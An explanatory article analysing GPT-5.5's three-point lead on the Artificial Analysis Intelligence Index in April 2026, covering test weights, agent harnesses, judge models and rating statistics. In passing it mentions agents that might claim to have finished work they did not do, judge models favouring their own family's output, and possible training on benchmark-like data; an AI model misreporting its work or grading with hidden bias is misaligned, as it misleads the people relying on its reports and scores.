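# GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: test-by-test results and the source of its three-point lead

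## What was reported in April 2026 and how the index is calculated

GPT-5.5 is a large language model that OpenAI released on 23 April 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index, a score from 0 to 100, by averaging a language model's results on a set of tests. On the day of the release, the firm reported that GPT-5.5 scored 60 at its highest setting. Until then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had shared first place with 57 each.

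Buyers of AI models look at indices like this one because no single test covers everything they want a model for, and because the companies that sell models choose which results to advertise. But two models can reach the same average with quite different results on individual tests, and a lead can come from a few heavily weighted tests. GPT-5.5 took first place on only two of the ten tests in the index, so its score of 60 means little without knowing how Artificial Analysis calculates it.

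### Artificial Analysis and its access to the model

Micah Hill-Smith, a former McKinsey consultant, and George Cameron founded Artificial Analysis, which is based in San Francisco. In 2024 it was still a side project in a Sydney basement, according to Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), an interview with the founders. The investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross then gave it a full seed round. Artificial Analysis also lists Andrew Ng, Adam D'Angelo, Clem Delangue, Guillermo Rauch, Shawn Wang and Charlie Songhurst among its backers. Summify's *Artificial Analysis*, a digest of the same interview, describes two lines of business, public data on models and private benchmarking for companies that build AI.

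The firm is independent in the sense that no model developer owns it or runs its tests, but it has ties to the industry it grades. Its paying customers may include companies whose models it ranks. D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, discloses his investment in the firm. These ties are not evidence that any particular score is wrong.

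OpenAI let Artificial Analysis test GPT-5.5 before its public release. According to the firm's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), the access covered all five of the model's settings, so a full set of results could appear on release day. OpenAI's release post, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), cites the index, lists the ten tests and notes that an outside party ran them.

### The standings on 23 April

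The five settings are levels of reasoning effort, which control how much intermediate text a model writes to think before it answers. OpenAI's levels for GPT-5.5 are non-reasoning, low, medium, high and xhigh. More effort usually improves the score, but it produces more text and costs more. Anthropic calls its top setting "max", and one company's "high" may not match another's, so a ranking like this one compares each developer's best setting rather than equal amounts of thinking.

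| Model and setting | Developer | Intelligence Index (v4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | Anthropic | 57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 57 |

These scores are rounded to whole numbers, which matters a little when the gap is three points. Mikhail Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark results in a newsletter, recorded an unrounded 57.28 for Claude Opus 4.7 in April. A score that rounds to 60 lies between 59.5 and 60.5, so GPT-5.5 was between 2.2 and 3.2 points ahead. GPT-5.5 at medium effort scored 56.7 before rounding, so it and Opus 4.7 both appear as 57.

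When Artificial Analysis introduced this version of the index in January 2026, it estimated that the 95% confidence interval was narrower than ±1%, based on running certain models more than ten times, according to VentureBeat. Chance variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the three-point lead. The interval covers only that variation, not whether these ten tests and their weights were the right ones to use.

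### How one test produces a score

Most of the ten tests report a figure known as pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed when each attempt counts on its own. A model that fails a task once and solves it on the next run gets one success out of two. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines it over every attempt at every task:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here pᵢ is 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 otherwise, and k is the total number of attempts. Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of command-line work, has 44 tasks, and the firm runs each three times, for a total of 132 attempts. The aggregator page *AI Benchmark Model* gives GPT-5.5 at medium effort a score of 0.5758, which corresponds to 76 successes. With so few tasks, one success more or less changes the result by about three quarters of a point, so a score published to a decimal place can look more precise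 than it is.

On some tests the model works as an agent, using tools such as a command line over many steps until it finishes the task or runs out of turns. A language model only produces text, so separate software, called a harness, runs its commands on a computer and returns the output. The harness also supplies the instructions and sets the limits. Artificial Analysis uses a harness named Terminus 2 for Terminal-Bench Hard and its own harness, Stirrup, for office work. The same model can score differently in different harnesses. For instance, a cap on turns hurts a model that works in many small steps. Using one harness for every model on a given test keeps the comparison fair within that test, but the scores do not carry over to other set-ups.

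When a simple program can't check an answer, the firm uses a judge model, a language model that grades or compares other models' work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the judge receives the correct answer and decides whether the model's answer means the same thing. The judge has far more discretion on GDPval-AA, the test of office work, where it compares files from two unidentified models for the same assignment and picks the better one or declares a tie. For part of the time this version was in use, the judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which is also in the table above.

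The firm turns those head-to-head verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side should win. These ratings must be converted to a 100-point scale before they can be averaged with the nine other scores. For AA-Briefcase, an office-work test that joined the index later in 2026, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. If the same rule applied to GDPval-AA in April, GPT-5.5's rating of 1785 entered the index as 64.25 out of 100.

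### Ten tests, four categories

Version 4.0 of the index was in use from January to June 2026. The best models had reached 73 points on the previous version, partly because they all did similarly well on some of the tests. Artificial Analysis dropped three of those tests, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles), and added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt, which lowered scores. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2 led with 50 points when version 4.0 launched, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 48. The top score rose by ten points between January and late April.

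The calculation is a weighted average. Each test score s, on a scale of 0 to 100, gets multiplied by a weight w, and the products are added up:

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀, where the weights sum to 1

The index divides its tests into four categories, Agents, Coding, General and Scientific Reasoning, each worth 25% of the total. *LLM Benchmark Results*, a comparison page from early 2026, shows which category each test belonged to. The weights of the individual tests are less certain, and the table shows how certain each one is.

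| Category | Component test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produce office documents, spreadsheets and slides | 220 | 16.7% (estimate) |
| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Help a simulated customer with a phone fault | 114 | 8.3% (estimate) |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete technical jobs on a command line | 44 | 16.7% (derived) |
| Coding | SciCode | Write Python code for scientific problems | 338 sub-problems | 8.3% (derived) |
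| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts, or decline to answer | 6,000 | 12.5% (reported) |
| General | AA-LCR | Reason over about 100,000 tokens of documents | 100 | 6.25% (estimate) |
| General | IFBench | Follow exact instructions on form and wording | 294 | 6.25% (estimate) |
| Scientific Reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 2,158 | 12.5% (estimate) |
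| Scientific Reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions | 198 | 6.25% (estimate) |
| Scientific Reasoning | CritPt | Solve unpublished research-level physics problems | 70 | 6.25% (estimate) |

(A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word.)

Because the tests are weighted differently, ten more points on Terminal-Bench Hard raise the index by about 1.7, while ten more on IFBench raise it by 0.6. To gain three index points from a single test, a model would have to improve by 18 points on Terminal-Bench Hard or by 48 on IFBench. Artificial Analysis also built or selected the tasks in AA-Omniscience, AA-LCR and Terminal-Bench Hard, according to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of what such benchmarks measure.

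Only the AA-Omniscience weight comes directly from a report published at the time. VentureBeat reported weights of 6.25% for accuracy (the share of all questions that a model answers correctly) and 6.25% for hallucination rate (the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining). Together they make up 12.5% of the index, which leaves 12.5% for the other two General tests combined.

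For the Coding pair, arithmetic supplies the answer. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Coding Index, which combines Terminal-Bench Hard and SciCode. Design for Online's *GPT-5.5 (medium)* reproduces the firm's figures for the model at medium effort: 57.6 on Terminal-Bench Hard, 53.5 on SciCode and 56.2 on the Coding Index. If w is the share of Terminal-Bench Hard, then

57.6w + 53.5(1 − w) = 56.2, so w = 2.7 / 4.1 ≈ 0.66

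Equal shares would have given 55.5 or 55.6. Terminal-Bench Hard therefore counts twice as much as SciCode, if the Coding Index uses the same proportions as the main index. The full list of weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published when it announced the next version, 4.1, in June supports that reading, with 16% for the successor to Terminal-Bench Hard and 8% for SciCode.

In the same list, Humanity's Last Exam has a weight of 12%, and GPQA Diamond and CritPt have 6% each. The Scientific Reasoning category's share had by then fallen from 25% to 24%, so the table scales these weights back up to total 25%. This assumes that the firm kept the proportions within the category the same, which it probably did.

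The two Agents tests are the weakest part of the reconstruction, because in June Artificial Analysis changed both tests and raised the category's share to 34%. As a check on the estimate, applying the table's weights to GPT-5.5's own scores gives 60.1, which rounds to the published 60. Equal weights for the two Agents tests would give 61.2, which does not. The calculation uses Artificial Analysis's results for the xhigh setting on most of the tests, though some have been regraded since April. It substitutes medium-effort scores for τ²-Bench Telecom and AA-LCR, and uses the converted rating of 64.25 for GDPval-AA.

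However, the firm's Agentic Index score of 74.7 for GPT-5.5 at medium effort is evidence against a two-to-one split, which would require a GDPval-AA rating of about 1820, higher than the model achieved at xhigh. Equal shares would require about 1650, which is believable. Perhaps the Agentic Index is a plain average and the main index is weighted. Until an archived copy of the firm's weights is available, the best estimate is that GDPval-AA makes up between 12.5% and 16.7% of the main index, with the higher figure more likely.

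### What "five headline evaluations" means

The announcement on 23 April opened its list of findings with the line "OpenAI tops five headline evaluations". The details that follow divide the five between several OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 (xhigh) led three tests: Terminal-Bench Hard, GDPval-AA and APEX-Agents-AA. It trailed other OpenAI models on CritPt and AA-LCR. Some reports wrongly credited GPT-5.5 with all five first places.

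The "headline evaluations" also include tests outside the ten in the index. One is APEX-Agents-AA, which sets agents tasks from professional services. Artificial Analysis had only just begun to host it, and it did not count toward the index score of 60. GPT-5.5 therefore came first on only two tests in the index, though they are two of the most heavily weighted. It also had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but accuracy is only half of that test's weight, and GPT-5.5 did badly on the other half, which concerns wrong guesses.

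Artificial Analysis also said that GPT-5.5 came second to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on three more tests, but did not name them. AA-Omniscience is not one of them, since Doroshenko lists Claude Opus 4.7 second on that test. The remaining candidates are SciCode, Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, IFBench and τ²-Bench Telecom. The three are most likely SciCode, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, which all test scientific or expert knowledge and on which Google's model was strong, but this is an inference.

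For τ²-Bench Telecom, the firm reported only a seven-point gain over GPT-5.4 and gave no rank. The announcement does not mention SciCode, IFBench, Humanity's Last Exam or GPQA Diamond by name. These four of the ten index tests make up about a third of the index, as much as Terminal-Bench Hard and GDPval-AA combined.

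## Agent tasks scored by a program: Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom

Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom together make up about a quarter of the index. In both, the model works as an agent, and a program, not a judge model, checks the result after the agent stops. GPT-5.5 led Terminal-Bench Hard but finished behind a much smaller model on τ²-Bench Telecom.

### A command-line job from start to finish

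Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute built Terminal-Bench in 2025 with help from open-source contributors. Artificial Analysis took the subset labelled "hard" from the 14 August 2025 version and left out a few tasks that had problems with outside dependencies. The remaining 44 tasks include ordinary engineering, such as modernising a COBOL program or configuring a web server, as well as breaking an old cipher, installing Windows XP and playing the text adventure Zork.

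In one of the 44 tasks, the agent has to train a text classifier with a library called fastText. Vals AI, another testing firm, uses the same task as the example on its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* results page. The agent gets a folder of Yelp reviews and has to produce a classifier that takes up less than 150 MB and reaches an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews the agent can't see. The size limit makes the accuracy target harder to reach, because an easy way to make such a classifier more accurate is to make it bigger.

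In each round, the Terminus 2 harness shows the model the current state of the terminal, and the model replies with its next commands in a fixed format. A round counts as one step. If the reply isn't in the right format, the harness sends a warning and prompts the model again. On the fastText job, a sensible agent would look at the data, train a first classifier, check its size, test it on reviews held out from training, and adjust.

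When the agent stops, the task's own test scripts run. The attempt passes only if every test passes, so a classifier gets no credit if its accuracy is 0.61 or its size is 151 MB. The model gets three attempts at each task, and each attempt is limited to 100 steps, two hours and a total of one million input tokens.

### A support call in which both sides can act

Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, developed τ²-Bench with researchers from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. In older tests of this kind, only the agent could change anything, and the customer just supplied information. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave the customer a simulated phone to operate. The agent can look up accounts and change settings on the company's side, such as roaming, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode or look at the status bar. The agent therefore has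 to diagnose the problem with a phone it can't see and talk the customer through the repair.

The customer is also a language model. Its instructions are to reveal information only when asked, to use the phone only when the agent requests it, and to refuse requests to do several things at once. Some cases also give the customer a personality. One is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered easily and worries that restarting the phone will delete her photos.

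A program assembles the cases from small faults. Each fault comes with code to create the problem, code to repair it, and code to check whether the repair worked. The program combines faults from 15 groups and confirms that the checks pass only after the last repair, so every case can be solved and none starts out solved. This produced 2,285 cases, from which Barres and colleagues picked 114 with two to nine faults each: 29 about lost service, 36 about mobile data, and 49 about picture messages. The picture-message cases are the longest, with an average of six required actions and a maximum of twelve.

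In one of the simpler cases, a customer called John Smith reports that his phone shows "No Service". The program has turned on airplane mode and loosened the SIM card. In Barres and colleagues' sample call, the agent looks up the account, then asks him to check the phone's status and turn off airplane mode. He still has no signal, and the SIM status shows an invalid card. He takes the card out and puts it back, and the signal returns. The program scores the call only on whether the phone's service status is "connected" at the end.

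Artificial Analysis ran each of the 114 cases three times, for 342 attempts per model, and stopped any call after 100 steps. The open model Qwen3 235B played the customer, with reasoning switched off. Because anyone can download that model, the firm could use the same customer for every agent it tested, without relying on a company that might change or withdraw it.

### Scores in April 2026

Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded 60.6% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench Hard and 57.6% for GPT-5.4, both at xhigh. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 80 of 132 attempts and GPT-5.4 in 76. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led this test in February, but GPT-5.4 was in first place just before GPT-5.5 came out, so neither Gemini nor Claude Opus 4.7 can have scored above 57.6%.

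Artificial Analysis announced a seven-point gain on τ²-Bench Telecom without giving the scores, so they have to be estimated. The aggregator page *GPT-5.5 (high)* lists 93.0% for the model at high effort, one setting below xhigh, which corresponds to 318 successes in 342 attempts. If the xhigh score was close to that, GPT-5.4 scored about 86%.

| Model and setting | Terminal-Bench Hard | τ²-Bench Telecom |
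|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 60.6% | about 93% (estimate) |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 57.6% | about 86% (estimate) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 57.6% or lower | 98.5% or lower |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.6% or lower | 98.5% or lower |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 57.6% or lower | 98.8% |

GLM-4.7-Flash, which led τ²-Bench Telecom, is a small open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. It failed four of 342 attempts. Z.ai's GLM-5V-Turbo was second with 98.5%. GLM-4.7-Flash's lead on this test does not make it a better agent than GPT-5.5 in general. In Doroshenko's combined rating of 1,064 models, which draws on many benchmarks, GPT-5.5 at xhigh was sixth and GLM-4.7-Flash was 189th.

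The most likely reason a small model can do so well on this one test is that it was trained on similar support calls. Sierra published the code and the data, so a developer can generate thousands of such calls for training. There is no direct evidence that Z.ai did this. But the 189th-ranked model beats the sixth-ranked one on this test, so the test probably measures familiarity with this kind of call at least as much as general ability.

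### What a program can check

The main advantage of both tests is that an agent can't pass just by claiming success. A model fails if it says it has trained the classifier but the file is missing, or if it tells the customer that the phone now works when it doesn't. Running the checks again on the same final state will also give the same verdict, which isn't guaranteed when a language model compares two slide decks.

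The τ²-Bench experiments also give some evidence that the test measured what its designers wanted, at least when it was new. Barres and colleagues ran the same cases without the customer, giving the agent all the phone's controls. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower with a customer than alone, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 25 points lower, so a good part of the difficulty lay in guiding another person. In June 2025, GPT-4.1 solved only 34% of the telecom cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%.

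The checks cover only the final state, so an agent that has the customer restart the phone three times for no reason still passes if the signal comes back. The agent also works from a manual that Barres and colleagues had language models write from the cases and their solutions, so the manual probably covers most of the faults the agent will meet. τ²-Bench Telecom therefore mainly tests whether an agent can patiently follow a procedure with an awkward customer, and tests diagnosis to a lesser degree.

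Terminal-Bench Hard has a different weakness, which is that it contains only 44 tasks. Each is worth 2.3 points, so a single task that GPT-5.5 always solved and GPT-5.4 never did would account for most of the gap between them. The tasks are less varied than their number suggests. They include two attacks on the same cipher, two versions of Zork, two image-rendering jobs and two repairs to the same astronomy library, and a model that can do one of a pair is more likely to be able to do the other. The tasks are also public, so solutions may be in the training data of any of the models, to an unknown extent.

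### Whether the limits favour some models

A cap on steps or tokens could decide some attempts, and the token cap is tighter than it looks. Agent software usually sends the model the whole transcript again at every step. If each step adds t tokens to the transcript (the model's commands plus the terminal's output), then after n steps the model has read roughly

t × n(n + 1) / 2 tokens

An agent that adds 1,000 new tokens per step reaches one million after 44 steps. To use all 100 steps, it must average fewer than 200 new tokens per step, which is a small allowance because a failed build can fill a screen with error messages. If Terminus 2 works this way, the cap favours models that write short commands and keep the output short.

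Artificial Analysis reports that the limits mostly stop models that are stuck in an unsuccessful loop, and that its tests showed "no consistent differences in performance". This is probably right on average, since a model that has failed for 90 steps will rarely succeed in the next 50. But it doesn't rule out a small effect on one particular model, and the gap on Terminal-Bench Hard was four successes. When the firm moved to a newer version of the test in June, it raised the limit to 250 steps and no longer listed a token cap among its constraints.

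It isn't clear that GPT-5.5 would be the one to benefit anyway. It used about 40% fewer output tokens than GPT-5.4 over the whole index, and OpenAI reports that it also needed fewer on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a later edition of the test. But the costs that Vals AI published for Terminal-Bench 2.0 suggest the opposite. With Terminus 2, GPT-5.5 cost $1.82 per task and GPT-5.4 cost $0.51, a ratio of about 3.6. GPT-5.5's prices per token are exactly double, so the remaining difference suggests that it used nearly 80% more tokens, unless the two runs differed in effort setting or in how much text the provider billed at a discount. If the same was true on Terminal-Bench Hard, the token cap would have lowered GPT-5.5's score more than GPT-5.4's.

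The step limit on τ²-Bench Telecom could also affect the longest cases. The call about airplane mode and the SIM card takes about two dozen messages if tool calls and their results count, and the firm counts every message as a step in the successor test. Checking and reseating the SIM card takes eight messages, and at that rate a case with twelve repairs would take nearly 100. Some models pass almost every attempt, so the limit can't make any case impossible, but an agent that asks for many extra checks could run out of steps.

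### Why OpenAI's own numbers are higher

OpenAI published much better results on release day, but they came from a different test. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it reported 82.7% for GPT-5.5 and 69.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, a lead of 13 points. That test has 89 tasks ranging from easy to hard, some of which (including the fastText job) are also in Terminal-Bench Hard.

The results from Vals AI help to separate the causes, because that firm ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on all four models with Terminus 2.

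| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0, reported by OpenAI | Terminal-Bench 2.0, run by Vals AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7% | 73.2% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.1% | 58.4% | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.4% | 68.5% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 68.5% | 67.4% | 1.1 |

GPT-5.5 scored 22 points higher in OpenAI's table than on Terminal-Bench Hard. The Vals AI result suggests that 9.5 of those points come from how OpenAI ran the test, and the other 12.6 mainly from the easier mix of tasks and the different limits. This split is rough because Vals AI applied a time limit instead of a step limit. The time limit may have lowered GPT-5.5's score, since its listed duration was 38 minutes, compared with 11 for Claude Opus 4.7.

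The last column shows that OpenAI's models did far better in OpenAI's table than with Terminus 2, while the two rivals scored almost the same in both. The rivals' figures probably come from runs with Terminus 2 or something very like it, while OpenAI ran its own models in a set-up that suits them better. OpenAI describes that set-up only as "a research environment". Using a favourable set-up is not improper, because customers also use models in software that suits them, but it makes the 13-point lead in OpenAI's table a poor estimate of the difference between the models. With the same harness for both, GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 4.7 points.

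A favourable set-up can also raise a rival's score. Doroshenko lists a Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranking in which GPT-5.5 has 82.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has 78.4%, ten points above Gemini's figure in OpenAI's table. GPT-5.5 leads Gemini by less than four points in this ranking, compared with 14 in OpenAI's table. GPT-5.5 is ahead in all of these comparisons, so its first place looks solid, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the harness.

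On τ²-Bench Telecom, OpenAI reported 98.0% for GPT-5.5 and 92.8% for GPT-5.4. It used the same test cases as Artificial Analysis, but the clearest difference is that OpenAI had its own GPT-4.1 play the customer instead of Qwen3. OpenAI also kept the benchmark's original prompts, and left out other companies' results because those companies had adjusted their prompts.

Both OpenAI models scored roughly five to seven points higher in OpenAI's runs, which suggests a common cause, plausibly the simulated customer. A simulated customer can ruin a call by misreading an instruction or contradicting its own goal. Barres and colleagues report that human reviewers found mistakes by the customer, played by GPT-4.1, in eight of 50 telecom calls, and fatal mistakes in three. The rates were far higher in the benchmark's retail and airline calls, where the customer has no phone to operate and acts on written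 instructions alone. Qwen3 plays the customer well enough for GLM-4.7-Flash to have passed 98.8% of its attempts, but GPT-4.1 may follow GPT-5.5's wording more reliably than Qwen3 does. Nobody has published an experiment that changes only the customer, which would settle the question.

### Why both tests left the index in June

Artificial Analysis replaced both tests with newer task sets on 16 June 2026. It said the new sets were more robust, harder and more realistic, and would better separate the best models.

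This is easy to accept for τ²-Bench Telecom, which was saturated, with the top models only about a point from a perfect score. By November, the best result listed in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* was 99.1%, one more successful attempt than GLM-4.7-Flash had managed in April. The replacement, τ³-Bench Banking, has the agent handle customer service for a bank. The agent has about 700 policy documents to search instead of a short manual, and some of the tools it needs appear only in those documents. A program still checks the state of the database at the end, but a judge model now assesses some of the written conditions.

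The case for replacing Terminal-Bench Hard is less obvious, because no model was close to a perfect score. The best score in April was 60.6%, and Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench Hard Benchmark* listed the leader, GPT-5.6 Sol, at only 65.9% by November. The successor, Terminal-Bench 2.1, consists of the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with repairs to faulty instructions and environments. Those tasks are easier on average, going by GPT-5.5's 73.2% with Terminus 2, and Vals AI retired version 2.0 as saturated. The better argument for the change is that the new scores are more robust. The new set has twice as many tasks, so each one counts for less, and the repairs reduce the number of attempts that fail because of a faulty task rather than the model. Some of the 40% that GPT-5.5 failed on Terminal-Bench Hard may have been failures of that sort. That would help explain why the top score hardly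 rose for months while models improved quickly elsewhere, though Artificial Analysis may simply have run fewer new models on a test it had dropped.

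## Office work graded by another model: GDPval-AA and APEX-Agents-AA

Artificial Analysis uses judge models to score office work because no program can decide which of two sales presentations is better. GPT-5.5 came first on both of the firm's office tests in April. On GDPval-AA, it had a very large lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 was small enough to be due to chance. APEX-Agents-AA didn't count toward the index, but it is a useful check on GDPval-AA because its judge follows a checklist, which leaves little room for subjective judgment.

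### From an assignment to a rating

GDPval-AA takes its tasks from GDPval, a set of work assignments that OpenAI published in 2025. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Within each sector, it picked the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. That gave 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing, industrial engineering and journalism. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 assignments based on their own work, and OpenAI released 220 of them, five for each occupation.

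An assignment is a written request, often with reference files, for a finished piece of work. An industrial engineer on the project described layout redesigns that involved measured drawings and walking distances. A retail executive described revenue forecasts and presentations for senior managers. The average assignment takes a professional seven hours.

Artificial Analysis gives each assignment to an agent in Stirrup, its own harness. The agent works in a sandbox (an isolated computer) that contains the reference files. It can run commands, search the web, read web pages and, if the model can process images, view them. When it finishes, it submits a short summary and a list of files. In April, the agent had at most 100 turns per assignment, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

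Next, a judge model receives the assignment, the reference files and the submissions of two models. Artificial Analysis converts documents to both text and images so the judge can see the layout as well as read the words. The submissions are labeled only A and B, in random order, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. The firm now documents version 2.1 of the test, but the changes it lists since April concern the judges, the turn limit, the sandbox software, an option to give up early and the rating scale, so the other steps were probably the same in April.

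The firm then looks for the set of ratings that best explains all the verdicts together, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. This method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that a model's expected share of wins depends only on the gap between the two ratings:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Only the differences between ratings matter, so this version of the test anchored the scale by setting GPT-5.1, with reasoning switched off, at 1000. After a first round against varied opponents, a model is mostly compared with others that have similar ratings, because an expected win provides little information.

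### A narrow lead over Claude and a wide one over Gemini

Artificial Analysis announced a GDPval-AA rating of 1785 for GPT-5.5 at xhigh, about 30 points above Opus 4.7 and about 470 above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The announcement didn't include margins of error, but a copy of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* archived on 3 June lists them for the same version of the test. The April figure for Opus 4.7 comes from Doroshenko.

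| Model and setting | Rating in April | Rating on 3 June | Margin of error on 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1785 | 1769 | −32 / +31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 1753 | 1753 | −41 / +40 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | – | 1674 | −34 / +32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | about 1315 | 1314 | −26 / +27 |

For a gap of 30 points, 10^(−30/400) is 0.841 and 1/1.841 is 0.54, so GPT-5.5 should win about 54% of its comparisons with Opus 4.7, or about 120 out of 220 assignments. For a gap of 470 points, 10^(−470/400) is 0.067 and the expected win rate is 94%, or about 206 out of 220. These are predictions from the fitted ratings, not counts of actual matches.

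GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 could be due to chance. If the margins are 95% intervals and the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap is the square root of 31.5² + 40.5², or about 51 points. April's 32-point gap could then be anywhere from −19 to 83, which corresponds to a win rate between 47% and 62%. On these assumptions, there was about a 90% chance that GPT-5.5 was really ahead in April. By June, when the gap had shrunk to 16 points, the chance was closer to 75%. The true margin is probably somewhat smaller than 51, because both ratings depend on the same fixed point and so share part of their error. The lead over Gemini is clear, since the same calculation for June puts the win rate between 92% and 95%.

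The margins may also leave out the luck involved in a single attempt. In the current version, each model does each assignment once. If that was also true in April, all of GPT-5.5's comparisons drew on the same 220 submissions. More comparisons would measure the quality of those submissions more precisely, but wouldn't show whether GPT-5.5 would do equally well on a second try.

### How the rating becomes a score out of 100

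Artificial Analysis doesn't state how it converted GDPval-AA ratings for the index, but the published figures fit the AA-Briefcase rule, (rating − 500) / 2,000, fairly well. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives GDPval-AA results as percentages. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rating of 1316 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. The other two ratings below come from the June leaderboard.

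| Model | Rating | Score by the rule | Published percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1316 (February) | 40.8 | 40 |
| GLM-5 (reasoning) | 1395 (June) | 44.8 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) | 1676 (June) | 58.8 | 57 |

Ratings drift as new models join, so a difference of a point or two is unsurprising when the rating and the percentage are months apart. A different kind of rule would produce much larger differences. For example, if the percentages were expected win rates against the model fixed at 1000, Gemini's would be 86%.

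If the two Agents tests count equally, GPT-5.5's Agentic Index score at medium effort implies a GDPval-AA rating of about 1650. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard for June lists 1650 for that setting, which supports both the rule and the equal split. The match also makes a 12.5% weight for GDPval-AA in the main index more plausible, though 16.7% still fits the total of 60 better.

By this rule, GPT-5.5's April rating converts to 64.3 points out of 100, Opus 4.7's to 62.6 and Gemini's to about 40.8. Before weighting, GPT-5.5 therefore led Opus 4.7 by only 1.6 points on this test and Gemini by 23.5. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the firm freezes a model's rating for the index when it evaluates the model. The later drift to 1769 should therefore not have changed GPT-5.5's index score of 60.

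Under this rule, a model would need a rating of 2500 to score 100, and at that rating it would beat GPT-5.5 in 98% of comparisons.

### What bias the judge could have

Artificial Analysis changed the judge once while version 4.0 of the index was in use, from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, after the older model was deprecated. It gives no date for the switch, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came out on 19 February, two months before GPT-5.5, so it was probably the judge by the time GPT-5.5 was ready for testing. The change hardly matters for the question of bias, since both judges are Google models.

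A common concern about judge models is that they favour work from their own model family. Patwardhan and colleagues saw signs of this in an automatic grader they built on GPT-5, which agreed less well with human experts when it assessed the work of strong OpenAI models. This fits earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. But a Google judge with this bias would have favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which finished about 470 points behind GPT-5.5. Self-preference therefore can't explain GPT-5.5's first place, and if it had any effect, the true gap to Gemini was larger. According to Summify's digest of an interview with the firm's founders, they say they tested Gemini 3 Pro extensively as a judge and found no self-preference, though that test covered only the older of the two judges.

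The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is more sensitive to bias in the judge. The judge belongs to neither model's family, but it may still favor one model's style. If the two models were equally good, the judge could produce GPT-5.5's April lead by giving it about five verdicts in every hundred that should have gone to Opus 4.7.

A model's style is still visible when its name is hidden. In the original GDPval study, human experts compared unlabelled files, but Patwardhan and colleagues warn that they may still have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

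Presentation can also decide a comparison. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for that study contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues then told the model to check its work, look at its pages as images, avoid unusual characters and keep its text short. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate against human experts rose by five percentage points, about as large as GPT-5.5's whole advantage over Opus 4.7 on GDPval-AA. The instructions also asked for correct content, so the gain wasn't purely from appearance, but most of the errors they targeted were in layout.

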